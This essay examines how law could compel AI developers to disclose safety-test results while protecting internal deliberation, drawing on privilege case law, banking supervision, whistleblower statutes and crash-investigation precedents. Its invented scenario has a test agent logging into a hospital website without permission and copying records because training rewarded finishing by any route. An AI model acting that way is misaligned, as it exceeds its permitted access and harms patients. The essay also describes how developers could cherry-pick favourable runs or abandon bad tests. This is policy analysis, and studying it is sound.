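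The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Blackmun called the predicted harm "speculative". Some reviewers might become less candid, he wrote, but others might support their opinions with specific examples to protect themselves from charges of bias. Similarly, a biologist who expects a regulator to read her memo might explain which questions in a test were too easy, instead of writing only that the test was too easy.

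Blackmun cited hardly any data for this prediction. Some of the best evidence since then comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them after five years. This let economists compare how members spoke before and after they knew their words would be published. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced less disagreement after the change. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that publication made less experienced members more conformist but also better prepared. Its measure of how much members influenced the discussion suggested that the better preparation mattered more than the conformity.

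Disclosure can therefore reduce candour, even with a five-year delay, without making the discussion worse overall. But central bankers don't expect their remarks to be read out in court, and fear of lawsuits may have a stronger effect. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about how companies respond to cyberattacks. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and strictly limited which employees could see the findings. Increasingly, they asked for no final report. They also frequently refused to give regulators anything in writing, in case sharing a document made the company lose its right to withhold it in court.

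These interviews can't show how common the practices are, and they concern written records more than conversation. Still, they are good evidence that some companies will go without useful advice to keep it from their opponents. They also suggest that a developer might share more with a regulator if doing so did not expose the same documents in a lawsuit.

### Whether companies would stop testing

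Publishing facts could also discourage companies from testing. An engineer can still write a frank memo about a score that will become public, but her manager may decide not to run the test.

The Ninth Circuit, in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), thought that companies would rarely react like this. Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on the deck. He blamed oil leaking from a defective mooring-line fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The trial court held that the privilege of self-critical analysis covered most of the minutes, though it let Dowling question witnesses about objective evidence of the leak. Dowling lost at trial, but the Ninth Circuit ordered a new one and told the company to produce the minutes.

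Hall argued that companies have strong reasons to continue routine safety reviews even if an opponent may one day read them. They want to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits, and a reputation for danger drives away customers and employees. Carmakers had kept testing their cars even after an internal memo about costs exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. She accepted that disclosure is more likely to inhibit an investigation after an accident.

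The carmakers' example shows that they kept testing, but not how hard they looked for faults. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some of the cybersecurity lawyers told the researchers that they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities. A commentary in the National Law Review warned that if courts stop protecting self-assessments, a company might run a greater risk by assessing itself than by doing nothing. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's similar concern that an AI developer under pressure to publish details of its internal governance might avoid examining its own practices too closely, though they think confidential reviews would reduce the problem.

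So the third step of the argument is doubtful when a company can choose whether to collect the facts. Lawmakers can deal with this by requiring companies to run the tests as well as disclose the results. A developer that must test for biological risk before every release can't avoid a bad score by skipping the test, but it could still avoid one by testing badly. The law would therefore have to set a minimum standard for eliciting a model's capabilities or let outside evaluators repeat the tests.

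Hall noted that it may be unfair to make a company give its opponents in court a damaging assessment that the government forced it to write. Voluntary tests do not raise this problem. Lawmakers could limit the use of required test results in private lawsuits, but injured people would then lose some of their evidence.

The privilege of self-critical analysis has since become too weak for a developer to rely on. In *Lund v. City of Rockford* (2017), Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston of the Northern District of Illinois described it as "moribund" since the tenure case. McGuireWoods' *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* (2026) accepts that narrow versions exist, mostly in medicine, but calls broader ones "urban myths". However, Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* quotes a trial court that presumed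 the privilege existed because most courts give it some recognition. Even a judge who recognises the privilege might not apply it against a regulator, because the D.C. Circuit held in 1980 that it does not cover documents a government agency seeks.

### How a developer differs from an agency

In the tenure case, the university also pointed to the government's own privileges. Blackmun replied that the president's privilege comes from the constitutional separation of powers and that Congress had written the agencies' privilege into the Freedom of Information Act, while a privilege for peer reviews had no similar basis. He also saw no principled way to protect universities without accepting the same claim from publishers, musicians and law firms. He left Congress free to create a new privilege, so a legislature would have to decide whether a developer's choices are similar enough to an agency's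 to justify one.

A developer and an agency may both have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether the public should bear a risk. Both also depend on junior experts to tell senior people what they would rather not hear. But a developer earns money by releasing a model, while much of the harm would fall on other people. Ford's memo about costs was presumably candid, and frank advice of that kind could help a developer make a more profitable decision instead of a safer one.

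Elected politicians also supervise agencies. Congress can cut an agency's budget and question its officials, and voters can remove the president who appointed them. A company's directors, by contrast, answer mainly to its shareholders.

*Sears* also usually requires agencies to release the reasons for the policies they adopt, but no general rule makes a company explain why it launched a product. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons, but that promise is part of a framework the company can rewrite. A law that protected developers' internal debates without requiring them to publish their reasons would give them more secrecy than agencies have.

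The public can't request a developer's records as it can a government agency's, so lawmakers can keep most internal debate private by requiring developers to disclose only the scores, the test conditions and the final reasons. A new privilege would matter mainly in investigations and lawsuits, when someone has already alleged harm and has the best case for seeing the documents.

### What lawyers can already keep private

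Companies have some protection in investigations and lawsuits. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material prepared because of expected litigation. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's chief lawyer had sent managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court let the company withhold the answers from the tax authorities. But it said the privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so investigators could still ask the managers about the payments. If an engineer emails her company's lawyer that a filter fails four times out of ten, the email may be privileged, but a regulator can still ask her how often the filter fails.

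A developer might try to hide more by having its lawyers order the safety tests. Whether this works depends largely on why the company needed the tests. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) describes a ruling by a federal court in Washington, D.C., that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered forensic reports on a cyberattack, because the reports were an ordinary part of business. A claim of privilege over tests that a developer's own safety framework requires before a release would probably fail for the same reason.

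Lawyers can more easily protect an investigation begun after something has gone wrong. National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Grants Extraordinary Relief in FirstEnergy Discovery Dispute* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused to make FirstEnergy, an Ohio energy company, produce the results of internal investigations its lawyers had conducted after a series of legal and regulatory actions. Under *Upjohn*, the company's opponents could still ask witnesses about the facts, but they would have to know what to ask.

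Lawyers can also influence what research a company does and which findings it keeps. *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a D.C. Superior Court suit over harm to teenagers on Meta's platforms, included a dispute over four documents. In them, Meta's researchers passed on lawyers' advice to "remove" findings about teenagers' vulnerability and to block or redesign research into harm to their mental health. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold the documents. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that these communications had done so, but did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

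Meta disputed the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported that in July 2026 Washington's highest local court refused to overturn the ruling, finding no clear and indisputable error.

In California, federal judges handling related lawsuits have been more protective of the lawyers' advice. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported that one judge had declined to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain documents about Meta's research. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang held that an employee's exchanges with lawyers who wanted changes to a slide deck were privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).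 But he ordered Meta to hand over the original deck. His approach keeps the legal advice private and lets outsiders see the research as it was before the lawyers intervened, though it can't help if the lawyers stopped a study before it began.

A company's reasons for a decision can be harder to separate from its lawyers' advice than its research is. Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement asked why the company had deleted datasets made from pirated copies of their books. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) recounts that OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason, then claimed attorney–client privilege when the plaintiffs asked for more detail. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had waived the privilege by disclosing the reason, and the court granted their request in part. A law requiring developers to publish their reasons for releasing a model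 should also specify whether publication waives privilege over the legal advice behind those reasons.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect material produced in a company's response to a cyberattack whether or not lawyers were involved, which would make lawyers less central to safety work. The company would also have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The equivalent for AI would be to protect staff discussion of a safety test and require the developer to publish the results.

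### Confidential exchanges with bank examiners

American banking already has a similar arrangement. Government examiners read a bank's internal records, question its staff and tell its managers about any concerns, and the managers reply. The bank examination privilege keeps this exchange confidential so that both sides can be frank. The D.C. Circuit explained in a 1992 case about shareholders' demands for such records that the privilege covers the examiners' opinions and recommendations and the bank's responses, but not purely factual material. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank can't use it to withhold something the regulator wants to release. A judge can also override it for good cause.

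Congress added another protection in 2006 by letting banks show their regulators documents covered by attorney–client privilege and still withhold them from everyone else. A similar rule for developers would remove one of the cybersecurity lawyers' reasons for giving regulators nothing in writing.

Under a version of this system for AI, an examiner could write to a developer that a biological test looked too easy, and the developer could answer frankly, without either letter becoming public. The model's score on the test would not be protected. Anthropic has voluntarily tried something similar by showing METR (2025) a draft internal review, but METR, unlike a bank examiner, cannot demand such documents.

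Banks also publish detailed financial data every quarter, so outsiders can judge a bank's condition without seeing what the examiners wrote. But the secrecy also kept depositors from seeing warnings about Silicon Valley Bank. Before the bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had identified serious weaknesses in how it managed risk, and the Fed published those findings only after the collapse.

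### Warnings that managers overrule

A warning that managers ignored may be what the public most needs to see. Suppose two developers publish the same score on the same biological test. At one, everyone on the advisory group thought the model was safe to release. At the other, three members asked for a delay and the chief executive overruled them. Most people would trust the second company less if they knew this, but they could not learn it from the published facts.

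Judges have ordered disclosure for much the same reason. The University of Pennsylvania had given the discrimination commission a letter explaining why it denied Tung tenure, but the commission needed the confidential files to check whether those reasons were a pretext. Blackmun observed that if there was a "smoking gun", it was probably in those files. Hall made a similar point in *Dowling*, that a company's safety records may show whether it knew about a hazard, thought it dangerous and sent anyone to repair it.

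If developers had to publish every internal objection, staff would probably put fewer of them in writing. Whistleblower law is narrower and protects an employee who takes a specific warning to someone with the power to act on it. California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

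The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to believe that the company broke the law. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated.

SB 53 might still not protect the biologist who thought her company's test was too easy. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Doubts about one test may not give her reasonable cause to believe that the model poses such a danger. The law protects reports to the authorities and within the company, but not to newspapers, and anyone who makes a report must still be willing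 to risk a career.

Regulators need to check the reports they receive. If the law let developers withhold their deliberations from regulators as well as from the public, regulators would learn that an employee had objected but could not demand the employee's memo or the record of what the chief executive did about it.

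## Which parts of a safety evaluation are facts

A law that required developers to publish test results but let them keep their internal debates private would have to define "results". Even a seemingly simple result, such as the share of tasks a model solved, depends on many choices by staff, who may disagree about any of them.

Government guidance sometimes separates measuring from interpreting. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI bodies, covers automated tests but leaves the interpretation of their results out of scope. Interpretation is harder to leave out of a real test report, because it begins when staff choose the tasks.

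*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, is a useful guide to what a reader needs to know about a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society before setting out its 28 criteria. These cover the threat, the design and grading of the test, the elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison such as human performance, and the interpretation. A bad test can still meet all of them, because STREAM assesses only the reporting.

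### An invented test

The following example is invented. A developer wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Staff choose 50 tasks, mostly laboratory problems to troubleshoot, and run them under three sets of conditions:

| Prompting | Safeguards | Tasks solved | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Off | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24 to 50% |
| Stronger elicitation | Off | 31 of 50 | 62% | 48 to 74% |
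| Stronger elicitation | On | 4 of 50 | 8% | 3 to 19% |

For the stronger elicitation, testers rewrote the prompts, gave the model a scientific database and let it make several attempts at each task. They did not try to trick the safeguards in the last run.

Before the tests, the company set an indicative threshold of 60%. If the model scores higher, five experts must consider whether it has crossed the company's risk threshold, meaning that it would give a novice substantial help. Three say it has not, and two say it has. In a memo, staff advise a delay. The company releases the model with its safeguards on.

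### From the tasks to the conclusion

Choosing the tasks takes judgment. Staff have to decide that troubleshooting is a good stand-in for the help a real attacker would need, and another expert might have picked different problems. Once staff have chosen, the number, subjects and format of the tasks are facts. STREAM asks for these facts, along with a sample question and a short argument that the test measures the danger.

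A test's format can change the finding. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model looked no better. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All four scores are facts, but a reader who saw only the first two would have missed the improvement.

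Which version of the model a developer tested is also a fact, although the model's name may not identify it. For example, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners, so a biology score for "the model" would be ambiguous. If a developer tested only an earlier version, STREAM asks it to estimate how much that version's abilities differ from the released version's, which is a judgment.

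In the hypothetical test, the same model solved 13 more tasks with stronger elicitation. The prompts, tools, time limits and number of attempts are recorded facts. Whether the testers tried hard enough is a judgment, because nobody can prove that a better method doesn't exist.

Scoring is purely factual only if an answer key settles every case. Laboratory advice usually needs a grader, who has to decide whether a small mistake would ruin the experiment. If the graders disagreed about five of the 31 tasks recorded as solved, and the company counted only unanimous passes, the score would fall to 26 of 50, or 52%, which is below the indicative threshold.

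Dividing 31 by 50 is arithmetic, but the interval around the result depends on assumptions. The interval estimates how the model would perform on a larger set of similar tasks, and the formula treats the 50 tasks as a random sample of that set, although staff picked them deliberately. Repeating the same 50 tasks many times would instead measure how much the model's performance varies from run to run. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, identifies unstated assumptions and confusion between different notions of performance as common faults in benchmark analysis.

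Confidence intervals are still worth publishing. *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's industry department (ISED) gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval is 74 to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

The comparison with the threshold has the same uncertainty. The score of 62% is above the 60% threshold, but the interval runs from 48% to 74%, so the model's rate on a wider set of tasks could be on either side. The company has to decide whether to act on the score or, more cautiously, on the top of the interval. Choosing 60% was also a judgment, though the number and the date the company set it are facts. The date matters because a company that has already seen a score of 62% could set the threshold at 65%. STREAM therefore asks whether the developer set its thresholds before or after the test.

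The experts' conclusion is about the world outside the test, so they have to consider how many novices would try to make a weapon, what else would stop them, and how much good advice would help. The two who think the model has crossed the risk threshold may accept every number in the table.

| Item | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 tasks | Mixed | Their content is a fact; their relevance to a real attack is a judgment |
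| The version tested, with safeguards on or off | Fact | The company's records settle it |
| The prompts, tools and number of attempts | Fact | The records settle these too |
| A claim that the elicitation was strong enough | Judgment | A better method may exist |
| 18, 31 and 4 tasks solved, and the percentages | Fact or mixed | It depends on whether an answer key or a grader decided each pass |
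| The interval of 48 to 74% | Mixed | The calculation rests on assumptions about the tasks |
| The indicative threshold of 60% | Mixed | Its value and date are facts; its level was a choice |
| 62% is more than 60% | Fact | Arithmetic, though the model's wider ability remains uncertain |
| "The risk threshold is not crossed" | Judgment | Experts with the same numbers disagree |
| The three-to-two split | Mixed | It is a fact about people's judgments |
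| The memo's advice to delay | Judgment | It recommends a course of action |
| The release | Fact | The reasons for it are judgments |

A statute that required developers to disclose only "facts" would leave the mixed rows open to dispute. The split among the experts would be the hardest to classify, because American courts sometimes let agencies withhold facts that would reveal their deliberations.

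### How each true percentage misleads

If the company published only the 36%, readers would conclude that the model fails most of the tasks and falls well short of the indicative threshold. They would not learn that it passes the threshold once testers make the kind of effort a determined attacker might make.

The 62% would mislead them in the other direction, because they might think anyone with an account could get help on six tasks in ten, although the version on sale solved only four of the 50. The higher figure still matters because it shows what an attacker could gain by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model.

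The company would probably be most tempted to publish the 8% score. From that alone, readers could not tell whether the model lacks the ability or has it but is blocked by a filter. They also would not know that nobody had tried to get around the filter, so they might take the score as evidence of how well the filter would resist an attack.

Publishing all three scores with the test conditions for each solves most of this problem. Readers can see that elicitation raised the score from 36% to 62%, and that safeguards then cut it to 8%. They can also see that the company has not reported a run in which testers attacked the safeguards, and can ask for one.

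### Results from before and after safeguards

The case for publishing both kinds of score comes from Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They want developers to test a version of the model that refuses nothing, and then test how well the safeguarded version refuses dangerous requests. Together the tests distinguish four situations:

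| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe, even for anyone to download | Perhaps safe now, but later models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Perhaps safe on the company's own servers, if the model is secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The invented model appears to belong in the lower left box, though the three experts who thought the risk threshold had not been crossed might put it in the upper left.

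Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what developers had published by early 2025. OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results for both versions. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not report how often it refused or how the safeguarded version performed. Google reported only on the safeguarded Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove the safeguards by retraining the model on their own data. Meta stated in a single sentence that it had not found that Llama 3.1 meaningfully helped malicious users, and did not make clear which version it had tested.

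To show why both results matter, the researchers tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough that the models would answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions as open requests, and the researchers kept the 39 that an AI filter classed as unsafe. Another AI system judged whether the models complied with these requests.

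| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 to 75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70 to 75% | 10 to 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10 to 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10 to 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the middle column, while o1 and Gemini look equally safe in the last. If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 may be acceptable on the company's own servers. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four models may be fit for release. These conclusions rest on the same measurements and differ only in the judgment about the threshold. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) describes the 60% limit as arbitrary.

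The experiment illustrates the argument well but measures the models only roughly. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%, before allowing for mistakes by the AI judge. Multiple-choice chemistry questions are also a weak proxy for the ability to make a weapon, and all four models are now old.

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it always refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable one, and that ability tests show how bad a failure would be. This is a good reason to run both, though for a weak model the refusal tests add little to the decision about release.

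Another objection is that a developer may have to build a version of its model that refuses nothing, which someone could steal. The danger is real, but many developers already build such versions for their own tests. In 2026 Anthropic reported how two versions of Claude Opus 5 did in a test on running harmful influence campaigns. The version trained only to be helpful remained far from able to run a campaign by itself, and the fully trained version continued to refuse.

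### Tests that developers run but do not report

A duty to disclose "results" must therefore cover the tasks, model version, safeguards, elicitation, grading and statistical method behind each result. Even that duty would be incomplete, because a developer could fully describe the tests it publishes and leave out others that went badly.

Suppose the invented model solves 62% of all tasks of this kind, and the company tests it on five separate random sets of 50. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and the lowest of the five would average about 54%. The company could publish only that score, with all its conditions, and so report a result below its 60% threshold without making a false statement.

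McCaslin and colleagues point to precedents in other industries, such as Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. They also cite evidence that AI companies have tested several variants of a model on general benchmarks to get a better score. On a dangerous-capability test, a company that wanted to look safe would instead want a low score.

STREAM partly addresses this problem by asking developers either to report results under different conditions, such as with other safeguards or tools, or to state that they ran no such tests. A developer that hides a bad run would then have to make a false statement, which a regulator could punish more easily than silence. However, STREAM applies only to the evaluations that appear in a report, so it does not reveal an evaluation that the developer left out entirely.

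Outside evaluators can catch some of these omissions. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who keep access to a model after newer ones replace it can repeat its tests, making it harder for a developer to publish only favourable runs. A developer could also register its tests in advance by telling a government institute which ones it will run and which scores would change its conclusion. The institute could later compare the published report with this plan. Registration would not prevent a developer from running a secret trial first, so it works best when a regulator can also inspect the test logs.

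### How much developers report

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were more detailed than most. Two analysts separately judged most of the chemical and biological benchmarks against each criterion, then all three authors settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

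Eight of the 23 criteria in the comparison were each fully met by at least one report for at least one test. Another eight were met only partly, and no report met the remaining seven. Reports met far fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-reported test, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google five of 19.

The reports omitted several facts that a reader would need for the invented test. None included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a specific statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Google models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and perhaps level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

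This is good evidence of what three documents left out, but weaker evidence about the industry today. The developers wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and all three analysts had helped write the standard. Reed and colleagues also thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Other developers published much less at the time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven companies in mid-2025 and found that Meta mentioned chemical and biological tests without giving any numbers, while DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no such tests.

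*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study, found that test conditions are usually missing from reports of AI performance in general. It collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

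Missing settings matter more because different organisations often get different scores. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported on the same measure. However, most of these benchmarks do not test for danger, and some settings may have been lost when the researchers gathered records from leaderboards and other public sources.

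The rules for testing are also unsettled. In early 2026, the US government sought comments on draft practices for automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A law could require developers to disclose their methods before experts agree on the best ones.

### Forecasts and staff surveys

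An expert's forecast is a judgment even when it is expressed as a number, like the Navy's estimates of dredging costs. STREAM asks developers to predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. A company can publish this forecast as its own view, and readers can later check it. Disclosing each expert's prediction would be more likely to discourage experts from being frank.

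For the invented test, the company could publish the three-to-two split without names, along with the question it asked the experts and their qualifications. The public would then know that the conclusion was close. In a group of five, colleagues may still guess who dissented, and dissenters may then hold back, as they did at the Federal Reserve, but a tally reveals much less than a transcript does.

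STREAM goes further and asks for a summary of any notable disagreement. Its model answer describes an imaginary safety team in which three of eight members dissented, and gives each dissenter's argument and the company's response. Some companies may volunteer this. Anthropic's decision to raise a risk level was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But a legal duty to publish each dissenter's argument would force companies to disclose the material that a protection for candour is meant to keep private.

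A staff survey also collects opinions, but it becomes evidence when a company uses it to show that a model is safe. METR explained that Anthropic based its finding about automated research largely on a survey of 16 employees because the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. Outsiders can detect that kind of error only if they see the tally. A developer that relies on a survey should have to publish the questions, the number of people asked and the totals, including blanks, but could withhold names and written comments.

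### Scores from AI graders

When an AI model grades the answers, the score is a fact about the grader's output, but the grader may be consistently too strict or too lenient. Suppose it never passes a bad answer but fails one good answer in five. A recorded score of 31 out of 50 would then mean that the tested model had solved about 39 tasks, or 78%. The confidence interval of 48 to 74% would not reveal this error, because it accounts only for chance.

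STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, cites research in which AI graders favoured answers from models in their own family. It asks developers to report which model did the grading, what instructions it had, and how often it agreed with human experts or another grader. The agreement rate is the most useful of these for a reader who can't see the answers. The instructions contain judgments, but they determine the score, so a developer that publishes the score should not be able to withhold them by arguing that disclosure would make internal discussion less candid.

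### An abandoned test

Suppose the invented company began a fourth run, in which testers tried to trick the safeguards, and stopped it after ten tasks. The model had solved six. The 95% interval for its success rate is about 31 to 83%, which is too imprecise to be conclusive but alarming compared with the published 8%.

A developer that stops a safety test early may have a good reason, such as broken software, or it may dislike the result. The number of tasks completed, the score and the date are facts, while the developer's explanation for stopping may be partly a judgment. If the law covered only finished tests, a developer could avoid disclosure by stopping any test that started badly.

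A disclosure rule should cover any test the developer planned as a safety evaluation and any result that reached the people deciding on release. Requiring developers to report every run would be excessive, because testers often try out prompts on a few tasks and fix faults before the real test begins. For an abandoned test, the developer would report how far the test got, its score and why it was stopped, but could keep the staff's discussion about stopping private.

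### Details that would help an attacker

STREAM lets developers black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen, if what remains still shows how hard the task is. Developers can also give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

ISED suggests that the public version describe the data in general terms, perhaps with artificial examples. For the invented test, the public could therefore see all three scores, the safeguard settings and a description of the tasks, while a government tester checked the transcripts and exact prompts.

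Developers may also want to hide test questions because later models may learn the answers during training if the questions become public, and the test will then no longer measure their ability. ISED suggests that a large share of the questions stay private and that impartial outside bodies are well suited to hold them. Publishing a single sample question would do little damage, so this concern does not justify hiding the whole test from readers.

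## Incident reports: events, causes and blame

Developers plan their safety tests but not their incidents, and they often have to describe an incident before they understand it. A full account has four layers: what happened and when, what caused it, who was at fault, and what will change. Suppose that a developer is testing an agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, and the agent logs in to a hospital's website without permission. The company's account might include these lines:

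| Layer | A line it might contain | When the company could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent logged in on 3 March and copied 200 records; staff noticed on 10 March | Within days |
| Cause | Training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any route | After weeks or months, if ever |
| Fault | A manager had put off closing the test system's internet connection | After a fair hearing |
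| Change | No test will run with a live internet connection | Within days if urgent, otherwise after the analysis |

Investigators can answer most questions about the event from logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools as useful evidence, and recommends which records developers should keep for investigators. Early counts can be wrong, so the company might have to correct the figure of 200 later.

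Finding the cause takes longer than establishing what happened because staff have to rule out other explanations, for example by changing the training and running the agent again. To decide who was at fault, someone also has to settle what the manager should have done and give her a chance to respond. The company could make urgent fixes before finishing either, such as disconnecting its tests from the internet on the day it noticed the problem.

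The logs will contain the same entries whether or not a court sees them, but the manager may say less if she expects to be sued or fired. Crash investigators have dealt with this problem for decades.

### Witnesses and mechanics

On 17 May 1956 a US Air Force bomber crashed shortly after leaving Denver. The only survivor, Jack Machin, remembered a propeller spinning too fast. He sued United Aircraft, which made the propeller assemblies, and demanded the Air Force's report on the crash. The Air Force refused. Its investigators couldn't force anyone to testify, so they promised witnesses that their statements would be used only for flight safety. The Air Force also said that company experts helping with investigations would not blame their own employers if the reports could be used against them.

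In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit required the Air Force to release only part of a crash report. The Air Force could withhold what private parties had told investigators, any conclusions based on those statements, and its own deliberations and policy recommendations. But it had to release the findings of the mechanics who had examined the wreckage, because the court reasoned that mechanics would do the same work even if a court might read their findings.

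The Air Force then offered the mechanics' reports with every opinion and guess deleted. The judges considered this disclosure too narrow, because the privilege would not cover a mechanic's opinion that the propeller was defective. They also refused to let the Air Force decide for itself which passages to withhold, and told the trial court to read the reports in full.

*Machin* therefore doesn't separate facts from opinions. A fact from a witness could stay secret because investigators had promised confidentiality, while a mechanic's opinion became available because investigators didn't need to make that promise to get it. In the hospital example, the manager who left the connection open resembles the witness, and an engineer who studies the logs resembles the mechanic. The comparison is weaker if the engineer also built the test system, because she would be analysing her own mistakes.

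After a later crash, the Air Force kept some testimony confidential without hiding the basic facts. In October 1973 a fighter's engine failed, and the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, was severely injured when he ejected. The Air Force held two investigations. In one, investigators gathered evidence for lawsuits and discipline, questioned witnesses under oath and made the record public. The other was meant only to prevent accidents, and its witnesses spoke confidentially and without an oath.

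Hoover sued companies responsible for his ejection equipment. Two of them asked for his confidential statement and that of the airman who had prepared his parachute. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Air Force could withhold both statements under FOIA's Exemption 5. The companies already had the full public investigation and some facts from the confidential one. Air Force rules allowed officials to release examinations of the wreckage, photographs, weather reports, maintenance records and similar evidence.

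According to the Department of Justice, the safety investigators passed their facts and the names of their witnesses to the other investigation, but not the confidential statements. The other investigators could then question the same people under oath.

This arrangement produced unusually direct evidence about candour. Samuel Alito, then a government lawyer, told the U.S. Supreme Court that investigators had compared witnesses' two statements in hundreds of cases. He said the confidential ones "frequently contain valuable information" that the witnesses had not given to the public investigation. Alito was arguing for the Air Force and gave no figures in that passage. The public statements were also sworn and could lead to discipline, so secrecy may explain only part of the difference. Still, comparing what the same person said about the same crash provides better evidence than predicting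 that staff will stop talking.

A developer could copy this system by letting staff speak confidentially to a safety review while a separate team prepared a public record from the logs. But the manager would have little reason to trust a promise of confidentiality if the people reviewing her conduct also decided her pay.

### A public report that courts can't use

For civilian crashes, the United States relies much less on secrecy. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, publishes its work in stages:

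1. A preliminary report gives only facts collected at the scene. It comes out about a month after the accident, according to NTSB's *Media Resources*, though NTSB's *Aviation Accident* gives two weeks as typical for private flying.
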